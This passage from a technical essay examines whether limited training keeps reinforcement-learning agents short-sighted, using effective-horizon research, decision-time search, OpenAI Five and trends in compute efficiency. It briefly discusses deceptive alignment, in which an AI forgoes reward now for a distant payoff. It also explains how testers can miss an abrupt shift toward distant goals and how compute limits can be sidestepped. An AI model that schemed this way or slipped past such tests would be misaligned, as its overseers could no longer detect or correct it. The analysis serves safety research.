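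If the host paid out all the winnings at the end of the evening, GORP would be unaffected, because it adds up the reward to the end of the episode anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar pair of tasks to show that the effective horizon can stay short even when an agent has to consider rewards T steps away.

The delay greatly slows a one-step TD learner. The reward for the first answer now arrives about 100 steps late, and a table with a step size of 0.1 needs roughly 1,000 sweeps to carry it back that far. The two versions of the quiz have the same effective horizon but need very different backup depths, so a short effective horizon does not guarantee that one-step bootstrapping will be fast.

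An older measure, the effective planning window, fits the argument from undertraining better. It is how many steps ahead an agent must look to act well if it ignores all later rewards, as value iteration starting from zero does. The window is 1 when the host pays immediately and 100 when the host pays at the end.

### The evidence from 155 tasks

Researchers need a table of all of a task's states to calculate its effective horizon exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for 155 tasks, a collection they call BRIDGE, which includes 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks have 3 to 18 actions, and every action has a predictable effect. They last 10 to 200 steps, and some end early because a longer version would have too many states to list.

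Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO for five million steps on each task. It found an optimal policy in 95 tasks, made up of 80 of the 104 (77%) where the random policy's values were enough and only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In most of those 15 tasks, adding a few steps of lookahead to the random policy's values was enough to act optimally. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155 tasks.

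If this is why deep reinforcement learning works, the effective horizon should predict how much training a task needs. The table compares it with four earlier bounds on the number of steps. The correlation measures how well each bound ranks the tasks that PPO solved. The typical error is the factor by which the median bound missed PPO's number of steps. The last column shows how often each bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

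| What the bound depends on | Rank correlation | Typical error | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 70 billion times | 63% |
| Episodes of random play needed to try everything | 0.35 | 6 million times | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |

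The last column makes all five bounds look somewhat better than they are, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the cut-off that worked best for each, and always guessing that PPO succeeds would be right 61% of the time. The ranking is still clear. The number of steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77 with the number PPO needed, so the effective horizon predicted how many steps PPO needed about as well as another learning algorithm did.

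The evidence on reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards to guide the learner, is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared the predicted change in training with the actual change. Predictions based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For predictions based on the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

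### Environments with chance

GORP depends on reaching the same state whenever it replays the same actions, which is impossible if chance plays a part. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that can estimate values for states it has never seen. The new algorithm is called SQIRL, for shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning.

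For each step i of the task, SQIRL plays m episodes, using the policy it has learned for the steps before i and random actions from step i onwards. It trains a network to predict the total reward from step i + k − 1 to the end of the episode, given the state and action at that step. It then carries these values back to step i with k − 1 bootstrapped updates and adopts the greedy policy for step i.

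The amount of experience SQIRL needs depends on a modified effective horizon, the smallest value of

k + log_A (1/Δₖ²)

over all k for which acting greedily after k − 1 rounds is optimal. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, Δₖ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. Small gaps are expensive because the learner has to estimate the values more precisely. With two actions, halving the gap adds two steps to the effective horizon.

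Laidlaw and colleagues tested SQIRL on versions of the BRIDGE tasks with "sticky" actions, where the environment repeats the previous action 25% of the time whatever the agent chooses. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. With five million steps per task, PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those that both failed. The amount of training it needed correlated at 0.83 with the amount PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

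SQIRL's score benefits from extra tuning. For each k from 1 to 5, the researchers searched for the smallest m that solved the task, but they tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning and don't claim it is as practical as PPO or DQN.

On six full-length Atari games, which last far longer than the BRIDGE tasks, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two. In earlier tests on deterministic versions of seven full-length games, GORP beat both algorithms in two and at least one of them in another three.

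### Few rounds, long foresight

These results undermine one version of the argument from undertraining. In the SQIRL experiments, each decision depended on at most four bootstrapped updates, yet the resulting policies were often optimal over a whole episode. Limiting an agent to a few rounds of improvement therefore does not necessarily limit its foresight. Random-play values contain information about distant rewards, even though they come from an agent with no skill. The second premise of the corridor argument, that the starting values contain no such information, is therefore false in this case.

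GORP and SQIRL both get their long-range information by adding up observed rewards to the end of the episode, so the results don't show that one-step bootstrapping is fast. If a learner estimated the random policy's values by one-step TD, starting from zero, those values would spread backwards as slowly as any others. The 104 tasks in which acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal don't show how long that would take, because Laidlaw and colleagues calculated those values exactly from the tables.

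DQN's results are more relevant because it learns by bootstrapping. It found an optimal policy in 117 of the deterministic tasks, but these tasks are too short to test the limit. Five million steps contain 25,000 episodes of 200 steps. If each episode counted as one sweep with a step size of 0.1, the corridor formula would put the boundary 2,500 steps from the reward, more than twelve times the length of the longest task. This calculation is rough, because a game has many routes and each episode follows only one, but it suggests that we can't learn much from BRIDGE about agents whose tasks are longer than their backup depth.

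The effective horizon also measures the experience needed, not the compute. GORP makes T separate decisions and collects new rollouts for each, so a task with a short effective horizon can still require a lot of training if T is large. However, the experience needed grows with the square of T, not exponentially.

### Random play and mathematics problems

The link between random play and good decisions is easiest to prove when the only reward comes from reaching a goal. Under random play, an action's value is the chance of reaching the goal after taking it. If actions have predictable effects, this chance is above zero exactly when some route to the goal remains. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action therefore never puts the goal out of reach.

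Laidlaw and colleagues prove that acting greedily on random-play values is optimal in every task of this kind. The difficulty lies in estimating the values. If random play reaches the goal with probability at least p whenever the goal is still reachable, the effective horizon is at most

H ≤ 1 + log_A (ln(2T)/p)

In one BRIDGE task, an agent in a small room has 100 steps to reach a green square. The value of p is about 0.0014, and the formula gives an effective horizon of at most 8.5. A more detailed calculation puts it below 1.64, so GORP needs about 61,000 steps. In a task where only one sequence of 100 actions earns the reward, p is so small that the formula gives an effective horizon of about 100, which is no better than trying every sequence.

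He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a checker marks the finished answer right or wrong. They prove that choosing the token with the highest random-play value at every step would always produce a right answer if one exists. This result can't be applied directly, because a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

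The practical algorithm, ROVER, therefore samples answers from a pretrained language model. It raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, to 48.4% over seven tests, compared with 41.1% for the best of four standard training methods. The advantage was much smaller on a model half the size (36.5% against 35.3%).

ROVER's training target includes a bootstrapped term, but it also gives every token the result of the whole answer directly. ROVER's success is therefore evidence that simple training can teach a model to work towards a distant result, but not that one-step bootstrapping is enough.

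### Doubts about the measure

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't account for generalization across states, which can spread value much further than a table would. Later work suggests that this omission matters. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on small grid worlds and simplified versions of two Atari games, showing the agent each game as either an image or a list of numbers. They then tried to predict the agent's regret from the type of game, the input format and three difficulty measures, including one they call the effective horizon.

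A single model fitted to all the results explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained 60% when the agent received numbers and 30% when it received images. How hard a task is for a network evidently depends a lot on the input format, which doesn't change the effective horizon. But the paper doesn't define its effective-horizon measure, so it isn't clear that the result applies to Laidlaw and colleagues' version. It also measures regret, whereas they measured how long it takes to find an optimal policy.

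Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, found problems with two other measures of difficulty. Both run many networks with random weights and check how strongly the weights affect the results. One measure ranked a robot arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other ranked tasks that reward the robot only for reaching its target as easier than tasks that also reward it for getting closer. The effective horizon differs from these measures because it uses random actions and accounts for planning, so the finding is only a general warning against judging difficulty by random behaviour.

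The effective horizon is also impractical as a safety measure. To calculate it, a developer needs a table of every state in the environment, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to list tens of millions of states for some fairly simple games. Nobody could make such a table for a company's computer network. The effective horizon also applies only to tasks with a fixed set of separate actions, which rules out most robots.

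### Tasks that need long lookahead

In 36 of the deterministic BRIDGE tasks, random-play values were not enough to find an optimal policy, and PPO also failed to find one. Poor exploration often causes such failures, and according to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers still poorly understand how to explore systematically when rewards are rare.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a task with an effective horizon of at most H that takes on the order of T²A^H/H steps to solve. In such tasks, a small training budget prevents an agent from learning to reach a distant reward. But an agent that fails in this way isn't always short-sighted, because it may just wander if there is no nearby reward to pursue.

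Short-sighted behaviour appears when a nearby reward competes with a distant one. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, one first action pays 0.75 immediately, while one exact sequence of T actions pays 1 at the end. With two actions per step, an agent that plans every step but the last expects only 0.5 from the long sequence, because it assumes it will choose the last action at random. It therefore takes the 0.75, and only an agent that plans the entire task gets the 1.

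Deceptive alignment resembles this example because the AI system gives up something now for a payoff it can get only by behaving carefully for a long time. If random actions would ruin the plan, the system cannot tell from random-play values that the plan is worthwhile.

Few advanced agents start from random behaviour. The effective horizon can also be calculated using rollouts from a more skilled policy, which can shorten it considerably. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of the BRIDGE tasks, some trained on human play and others on similar games. They report that the recalculated effective horizon accurately predicted how much pretraining changed the amount of training PPO needed.

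The robot's corridor shows how large the change can be. If the corridor has 100 cells with side doors, the right turn is worth about 10⁻²⁹ under random play, so the robot would have to plan almost the entire walk to see that this turn beats the coin. If the robot walks past each door 99% of the time, it reaches the prize on 37% of its trips. The right turn is then worth 3.7, so planning one step ahead is enough.

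## Can search at decision time make up for a short-sighted value function?

An agent without a skilled policy to roll out can still look further ahead by simulating more steps before it acts. A limit on training compute does not restrict this search.

### Adding search to an undertrained table

An agent that searches d steps ahead, using values from K rounds of value iteration started at zero, chooses the action that leads to the best discounted return over K + d steps. It scores each d-step plan by adding the discounted rewards along the way to γᵈ times the value estimate for the state where the plan ends. That estimate is the best discounted return over the next K steps.

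For the robot at the junction, with γ = 0.9, two rounds of value iteration leave the right turn's value at zero but give the second corridor cell its correct value of 9. A two-step search from the junction reaches that cell and scores the right turn at 0.9² × 9 = 7.29, which is correct.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing an action by a d-step search is equivalent to running d − 1 more rounds of value iteration and then acting greedily. The search provides this benefit only for the agent's current state, whereas the extra rounds would improve every estimate in the table.

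Search helps an agent in the longer corridor in the same way. After 1,000 sweeps with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the cell 150 steps from the reward has a learned value of less than a millionth, although its correct value is 0.86. The table shows what an agent finds by searching from that cell.

| Steps searched | Search ends at | Share of value learned there | Value found for cell 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
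| 0 | Cell 150 | Almost none | 0.00 |
| 30 | Cell 120 | 2.2% | 0.02 |
| 50 | Cell 100 | 51.5% | 0.44 |
| 70 | Cell 80 | 98.7% | 0.85 |

The 70-step search does not reach the reward, but it only has to reach cells whose values are nearly correct. If the agent could stop at cell 150 and take a coin worth 0.5, it would take the coin after a 50-step search and walk on after a 70-step one. Each step of search moves the boundary as far as ten more sweeps would. But if the reward were 10,000 steps away, the agent would need to search about 9,900 steps to reach cells with nearly correct values, so a very distant payoff could still be out of range.

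### How much the remaining error can cost

In most tasks the end points of a search still have somewhat wrong values. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than ε. A plan's score includes the estimate at its end multiplied by γᵈ, so the score is wrong by at most γᵈε. In the worst case, the agent underrates the best plan by that much and overrates a bad one by the same amount, so its chosen action is up to 2γᵈε worse than the best. It can repeat the mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is

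loss ≤ 2γᵈε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᵈε / (1 − γ)

For d = 1 this is a standard bound, which *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) credits to Singh and Yee. The paper also analyses an agent that carries out its whole d-step plan before searching again. This agent can make the mistake only once every d steps, so if its predictions are exact, its loss is at most 2γᵈε/(1 − γᵈ). At γ = 0.99 the two bounds are as follows.

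| Steps searched | Search again after every step | Carry out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198ε | 198ε |
| 100 | 73ε | 1.2ε |
| 500 | 1.3ε | 0.013ε |

These guarantees are weak for an agent whose value estimates are all zero. If rewards are never negative, ε then equals the value of the best state, which is the most any agent can lose. An agent that searches again after every step must search 528 steps ahead before the bound falls below that amount.

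Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a problem with γ = 0.9 where an owner repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The starting values are those of a policy that chooses at random, and they are wrong by up to 4.0. The bound allows a loss of 72.1, but acting greedily on these values loses at most 2.3. That loss is still large, since the agent gets 2.0 instead of 4.3 in the worse of the two states. One more round of policy evaluation and improvement reaches the optimum.

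The bound is loose partly because it assumes the largest error could be anywhere. In the undertrained corridor, all the large errors lie beyond the boundary, so a search that crosses it reaches states with smaller errors. Bertsekas (2024) gives another reason in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. He shows, for a standard problem in control engineering, that acting greedily on a value function is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations. Once the values are close to correct, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of their error.

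Bertsekas also states that with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough search picks an optimal action however wrong the end values are. This follows from the argument above. If the best action beats the next best by at least 0.1 in every state, the agent picks it whenever 2γᵈε is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a 299-step search is enough.

### What a deep search costs

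With A actions per step, there are Aᵈ plans of d steps. If the agent in the corridor can walk forwards or backwards, a 70-step search has to evaluate about 10²¹ plans. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) compares the computation search requires with its benefit in policy iteration, a training method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Searching h steps ahead in each improvement divides the bound on the number of rounds by h, but an exhaustive search multiplies the work per state by roughly A^(h−1).

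But from cell 150, those 10²¹ plans end in only 71 different cells. An agent that merges plans whenever they meet has to simulate only about 5,000 moves. Merging works wherever the agent can list the reachable states, but it helps much less in games like chess, where most sequences of moves lead to different positions.

For such games, programs search selectively. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that scores positions and suggests moves. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network suggests and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network scores that position, and the search includes the score in its averages for all the moves that led there. The score of a distant position therefore affects the evaluation of the current one immediately,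 without further training.

How much this saves depends on how good the policy's suggestions are. Suppose only one 70-step route works and the agent samples routes from its policy. If the policy picks each correct move half the time, the agent needs about 10²¹ attempts on average. At 90% per move it needs about 1,600, and at 99% it needs two. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) considers a tree with two branches at each point and a single solution at a random place d moves deep. If the policy has no preference between branches, the paper's general upper bound on the number of positions searched is (d + 1)2^(d+1), which is no better than trying everything. The paper also proves a lower bound close to the general bound for every search algorithm, so on some trees a better search method can't make up for a poor policy.

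An undertrained agent may have a poor policy as well as short-sighted values, and the poor policy would make deep search take too much compute. But an agent can learn a policy without a value function, by imitating recordings of skilled behaviour. If developers combine such a policy with an undertrained value function, the search may need little compute and still produce far-sighted behaviour.

Agents can also search over longer actions. Searching 12 actions ahead is feasible in many settings, and if each action is "go to the next room" and takes 50 steps, the plan covers 600 steps.

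Chance makes search harder because the agent has to consider every outcome as well as every action. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls, so five rolls in backgammon can form more than four million sequences, even without counting the choice of moves. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, therefore searched only one or two moves ahead. After searching, its 1996 version used its trained player to play out many games from the positions it had reached and averaged the scores, much as GORP does with random play. Bertsekas credits these rollouts with much of TD-Gammon's improvement.

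He also reports that AlphaZero plays far better with search than its network does alone, even though the network was trained extensively. He says experts believe long lookahead contributes more to the strength of modern chess programs than the trained evaluator does. This is evidence that search can correct a flawed value function, but AlphaZero's evaluator was not undertrained, and the search uses the exact rules of the game.

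Search can also speed up training if the learner stores what the search finds. Efroni and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In the simple version, the learner uses the search only to choose an action, then updates its estimate towards the old value of the state a few steps later. This update can increase the largest error. In their four-state example, the error nearly doubles with γ = 0.99, a two-step search and one-step targets. The better version updates towards the value that the search calculated for the next state. If the starting estimates are low enough, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γᵈ, where d is the search depth. With a 70-step search at γ = 0.99, each update at least halves the error, while ordinary value iteration guarantees a reduction of only 1%.

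### When the simulation is wrong

Search requires the agent to predict what its actions will do. Outside games, it usually has to learn a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Small errors add up over a long simulation. If a model predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets a whole 70-step plan right 93% of the time, a 1,000-step plan 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step plan about once in 22,000 attempts.

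Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound that includes this error. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and for every state and action the model puts at most a share εₘ of the probability on the wrong next states. If the value estimates can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, and the search always finds the best plan in the model, their bound simplifies to

loss ≤ 2γεₘ / (1 − γ)² + 2γᵈε / (1 − γᵈ)

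The first term is the loss from errors in the model, and it is the same at any search depth. The second is the loss from errors in the value function, and it shrinks as the agent searches further. At γ = 0.99 and εₘ = 0.001, the first term is 19.8, where the best possible return is 100. At εₘ = 0.01 it is 198, which exceeds the best possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

At γ = 0.99, an agent that acts greedily on a Q-function needs no model and loses at most 198ε. Ignoring the small second term in the search bound, search gives the better guarantee when ε is more than 100 times εₘ. A model with an error of 0.001 is therefore worth using if the values are wrong by more than 0.1. Undertrained values can be wrong by tens, so even a fairly poor model may improve on them. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds a similar dependence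 for agents that look only one step ahead, and model errors do more harm when the range of possible values is wider.

Sikchi and colleagues tested search at decision time on simulated robots that walked, handled objects and drove. Their agent, LOOP, learned its values without search and searched a learned model only when choosing actions. It needed much less experience than the same kind of agent without search. They suggest that errors in the values usually outweigh errors in the model when data are scarce.

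A search for the highest-scoring plan will also find plans that the model overrates. When LOOP learns from fixed recordings, it therefore trains several models and lowers the score of any plan on which their predictions disagree, which steers it away from unfamiliar situations. The payoff in deceptive alignment may come in such a situation, where no general bound on model error is likely to hold. Still, a designer could remove the penalty to get a bolder agent.

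### Learning about a new path

The slow spread of value is a reason to learn a model. Suppose a delivery robot has always taken a long route from its depot to a loading bay. Then, 200 steps into a trip, it finds a door that leads straight to the bay. A one-step TD learner with α = 0.1 soon raises the value of the cell beside the door, but the increase then moves back toward the depot at about one cell every ten trips. The value estimate at the depot will hardly change for most of the next 2,000 trips, even if the robot uses the door every time.

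A robot with a model can add a door it discovers to its map and replan on the same trip. It can also estimate whether other unopened doors are worth trying. If the company moves the loading bay, the map remains correct, but the old value estimates still lead the robot to the bay's former location.

However, an agent with a model still has to pass value back. Long simulations take more compute, and their later steps are less accurate, so many agents simulate only a short stretch and rely on a value function for the rest. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model and trains inside it, simulates about 16 steps at a time. If each round of training passes value back at most 16 steps, a reward 1,000 steps away needs at least 63 rounds to affect the current state's value.

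Whether this reply helps the case for undertraining depends on whether compute or experience is scarce. Making 2,000 simulated passes over the 200 cells between the depot and the door takes 400,000 updates, which a computer can do in about a second, while 2,000 real trips would take the robot days. In the depot, only an extremely low compute limit would keep the robot short-sighted. In a large environment with a compute-intensive neural model, each simulated step takes much more computation, so the limit could matter.

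### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search it takes to replace a given amount of training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks searched 64 positions per move during training. Jones then tested networks from various stages of training on a 9×9 board, with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

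Ten times more training let a network reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a search of a single position. A developer who cut training tenfold would therefore need about 15 times as much search to make up for it, and a hundredfold cut would require about 225 times as much. More search can make up for only so much lost training, because each network's strength eventually levelled off as its search grew.

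Choosing a single move takes far less compute than training, so Jones was surprised that search and training compute could replace each other at such similar rates. His explanation is that search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions the network might encounter.

Newer measurements of reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, suggest that extra compute at decision time can replace a proportionally larger increase in training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares charts that OpenAI published up to August 2025. On AIME, a mathematics competition, making a model's reasoning 100 times longer typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute. Ord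 therefore estimates that a tenfold increase in this training has about the same effect as a threefold increase in the compute used to answer. By that estimate, a developer who did a hundredth of the reinforcement learning could make up for it with about ten times as much reasoning per answer.

Compute used at decision time can't replace all training, because models need some training before longer reasoning helps them. Ord estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning let models make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, while raising the total cost of training by only around 1%. A small training budget can therefore be enough to let a model use much more compute for each decision.

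Ord's rate applies only to reinforcement learning. For training as a whole, he cites Jones and a 2023 analysis for the estimate that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more compute at decision time. Jones's own rate gives 225 times more compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's argument but objects that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a search that is too expensive today may soon be affordable.

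These exchange rates measure game strength and test scores, which also depend on how well an agent judges its immediate situation, so they don't show how many steps of foresight a given amount of search adds. Written reasoning is also looser than simulating actions and scoring the end points. But the measurements show that an agent's abilities are hard to infer from its training budget alone, since whoever runs the agent can choose how much compute it uses for each decision.

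## What happens when training continues or becomes cheaper?

More training improves an agent's values, whereas search at decision time leaves them unchanged. The extra training can abruptly turn an agent that ignores a distant reward into one that pursues it.

Take the long corridor again, with a reward of 1 at the far end, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999. In the cell 150 steps from the reward, the agent now has a choice. It can take 0.1, which ends the episode, or it can walk on. Walking on is really worth 0.999¹⁴⁹, or 0.86, so a fully trained agent would never take the 0.1. Suppose the training data still cover the whole corridor, for example because the agent learns from recordings of complete walks. After k sweeps, the learned value of walking on is

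0.86 × P(Binomial(k, 0.1) ≥ 150)

This exceeds 0.1 once the probability passes 11.6%, which takes about 1,360 sweeps.

| Sweeps | Learned value of walking on | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Less than 0.000001 | Take 0.1 |
| 1,200 | 0.003 | Take 0.1 |
| 1,300 | 0.03 | Take 0.1 |
| 1,350 | 0.08 | Take 0.1 |
| 1,400 | 0.17 | Walk on |
| 1,500 | 0.44 | Walk on |

The learned value of walking on rises smoothly, but the agent's choice depends only on which of its two options has the larger value. A tester watching the agent will see it take the 0.1 in every test for 1,360 sweeps, and could easily conclude that it places no value on the far end of the corridor. Reading the values helps a little, since the value of walking on passes 0.01 about 110 sweeps before the switch.

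Tests at shorter distances would help more. If the tester offers the same 0.1 only 50 steps from the reward, the agent switches after about 420 sweeps, and at 100 steps it switches after about 885. Linear extrapolation predicts a switch at 150 steps after about 1,350 sweeps, which is nearly right. But this method requires the boundary to move at a steady rate, and neural networks are less regular than tables. The tester also has to know where the reward is, so nobody can build a shorter version of an outcome they haven't thought of.

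Poor exploration and accumulated error can still hold up the switch. For example, if the agent gathers its own experience and walks past the 0.1 reward in only one episode out of ten, the switch takes about 13,600 episodes. But if the agent is short-sighted only because value spreads slowly, limited compute only delays the switch.

### How an undertrained agent gets more training

Suppose a rule allows each developer 1,000 sweeps. One developer uses the full allowance on the corridor agent and publishes its table of values. A second downloads the table and trains for another 400 sweeps. Both have followed the rule, but the agent now walks past the 0.1 reward. The second developer needed only about a quarter of the sweeps that this switch takes from scratch.

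The extra sweeps could also come from ordinary use. A robot that keeps learning on the job and makes ten trips a day down the corridor would switch after about five weeks. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes an agent that works out a plan by slow deliberation, then retrains its fast, intuitive part to carry out similar plans without deliberating, so that next time it can deliberate about what comes after. Such an agent trains while it is in use, so a limit on its training compute is hard even to define.

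Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished network on a new task, can start with values well above zero. If every cell in the corridor starts with a share c of its correct value, its share after k sweeps is c + (1 − c) × P(Binomial(k, α) ≥ d). With c = 0.12, walking on is worth 0.103 before the first sweep, so the agent already passes up the 0.1. The starting values can be far from correct as long as they make walking on worth slightly more than the near-term alternative.

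Large developers probably continue training old models routinely. In a reply on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published training curves that both companies do this.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is an early example of a long training run in which the developers kept extending the agent's horizon. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes, each team defending a base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per hero.

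Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent over ten months. The game and their code kept changing, so they developed "surgery", tools for moving a trained network into a changed game or a larger network without losing its skill. They performed more than twenty surgeries, one of which doubled the network's memory. Training from scratch after each change would have taken an estimated 40 months.

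During the run, the discount horizon was raised from 60 seconds of game time to 14 minutes, or from 450 steps to 6,300. The learner relied mostly on rewards observed over about 20 steps and bootstrapped beyond that, so information about a reward 6,300 steps away had to pass through roughly 300 successive updates. The run had about 7 million gradient steps, which left plenty of time for this.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a horizon of 3 minutes and resumed its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the agent they had started from, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect long-range planning in one trained from scratch. A second agent, Rerun, won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although its horizon rose only from 3 minutes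 to 6. This suggests that extending the horizon beyond 6 minutes wasn't essential.

These results are evidence that an agent can learn about rewards up to about 12 minutes away, much less than a whole game. From the first minute of a 45-minute game, a horizon of 14 minutes gives the final victory about 4% of its full weight, and a horizon of 3 minutes gives it less than a millionth. OpenAI Five could play well from the start because it also received rewards for gaining gold, destroying towers and other things that experienced players consider useful. In a small test without these intermediate rewards, the agent learned much more slowly. It seemed to play poorly early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Either the slow spread of value or discounting would produce this pattern.

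The network did learn something about the whole game, though. Berner and colleagues also trained it to predict, without discounting, which team would win. Each piece of training data covered only about 30 seconds, so except at the end of a game, the training target was the network's own later prediction. Information about the result of a 45-minute game had to pass back through 80 or 90 of these pieces, but the predictions still became fairly accurate.

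OpenAI then used the predictions to plan which heroes to pick, which the teams do in turns before a game. A program calculated the predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible line-ups, then searched for the picks that left the opponents with the weakest replies. After the world champions' first pick, its estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The discounted objective gave little weight to anything 45 minutes away, but a simple search program could use the network's predictions to plan for the end of the game.

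Later versions of OpenAI Five also seemed to invest for the long term. Early versions preferred large fights to building up resources, while later ones avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. More training may have made the agent more patient, but its developers were also raising γ, and the agent earned an immediate reward for every unit of gold.

Killing Roshan, a powerful monster, takes a team time and health now but gives it the Aegis, an item that can later bring a dead hero back to life. The account by Berner and colleagues doesn't show that OpenAI Five learned to make this investment from its distant benefits. Early agents were too weak to kill Roshan and learned never to approach him. More training alone didn't change this once they were strong enough, because they had stopped collecting the experience that would have corrected it. The developers fixed the problem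 by randomising Roshan's health during training, so that he was sometimes easy to kill. They also gave the team a reward of 5 for gaining the Aegis, the same as for winning the game. The agent therefore didn't need to learn the value of the Aegis from its effect on a fight several minutes later.

### How a fixed budget ages

Training also needs less compute over time, so a fixed compute budget allows a longer horizon each year. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute because Berner and colleagues started with the code and settings they had spent ten months developing.

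In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for language models. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because it depends on how much extra compute improves capability, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. They also assume that the rate of improvement is the same for small and large training runs.

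If training cost is proportional to the horizon, a sixfold yearly improvement means that a budget that reaches 100 steps today would reach 600 next year and 3,600 the year after. Other estimates of progress are slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year for algorithmic progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of training examples that game-playing systems need halves every 5 to 20 months. The table shows how long a fixed budget would take to go from 100 steps to 10,000 at each rate.

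| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Years until the horizon is 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing, slow end | 1.5 times | 11 |
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 9 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Game-playing, fast end | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 |

The compute needed for training may grow faster or slower than the horizon, rather than in proportion to it as assumed. In the corridor, a tenfold longer horizon takes a hundredfold more updates, so a sixfold gain in efficiency extends the horizon only about 2.4 times. If training needs a large fixed amount of compute whatever the horizon, as in Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment, the same gain can extend the horizon much more than sixfold while that fixed amount still takes up most of the compute budget.

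Ho and colleagues' capability score predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. With training compute fixed, better algorithms add about 0.3 points to the score each year (range 0.1 to 0.5), which corresponds to tasks about three times longer (range 1.4 to 6.3). At that rate, models trained with the same compute would be able to complete tasks 100 times longer after about four years. However, completing long tasks also depends on skill and on how long a model reasons before it answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how far ahead learned values reach.

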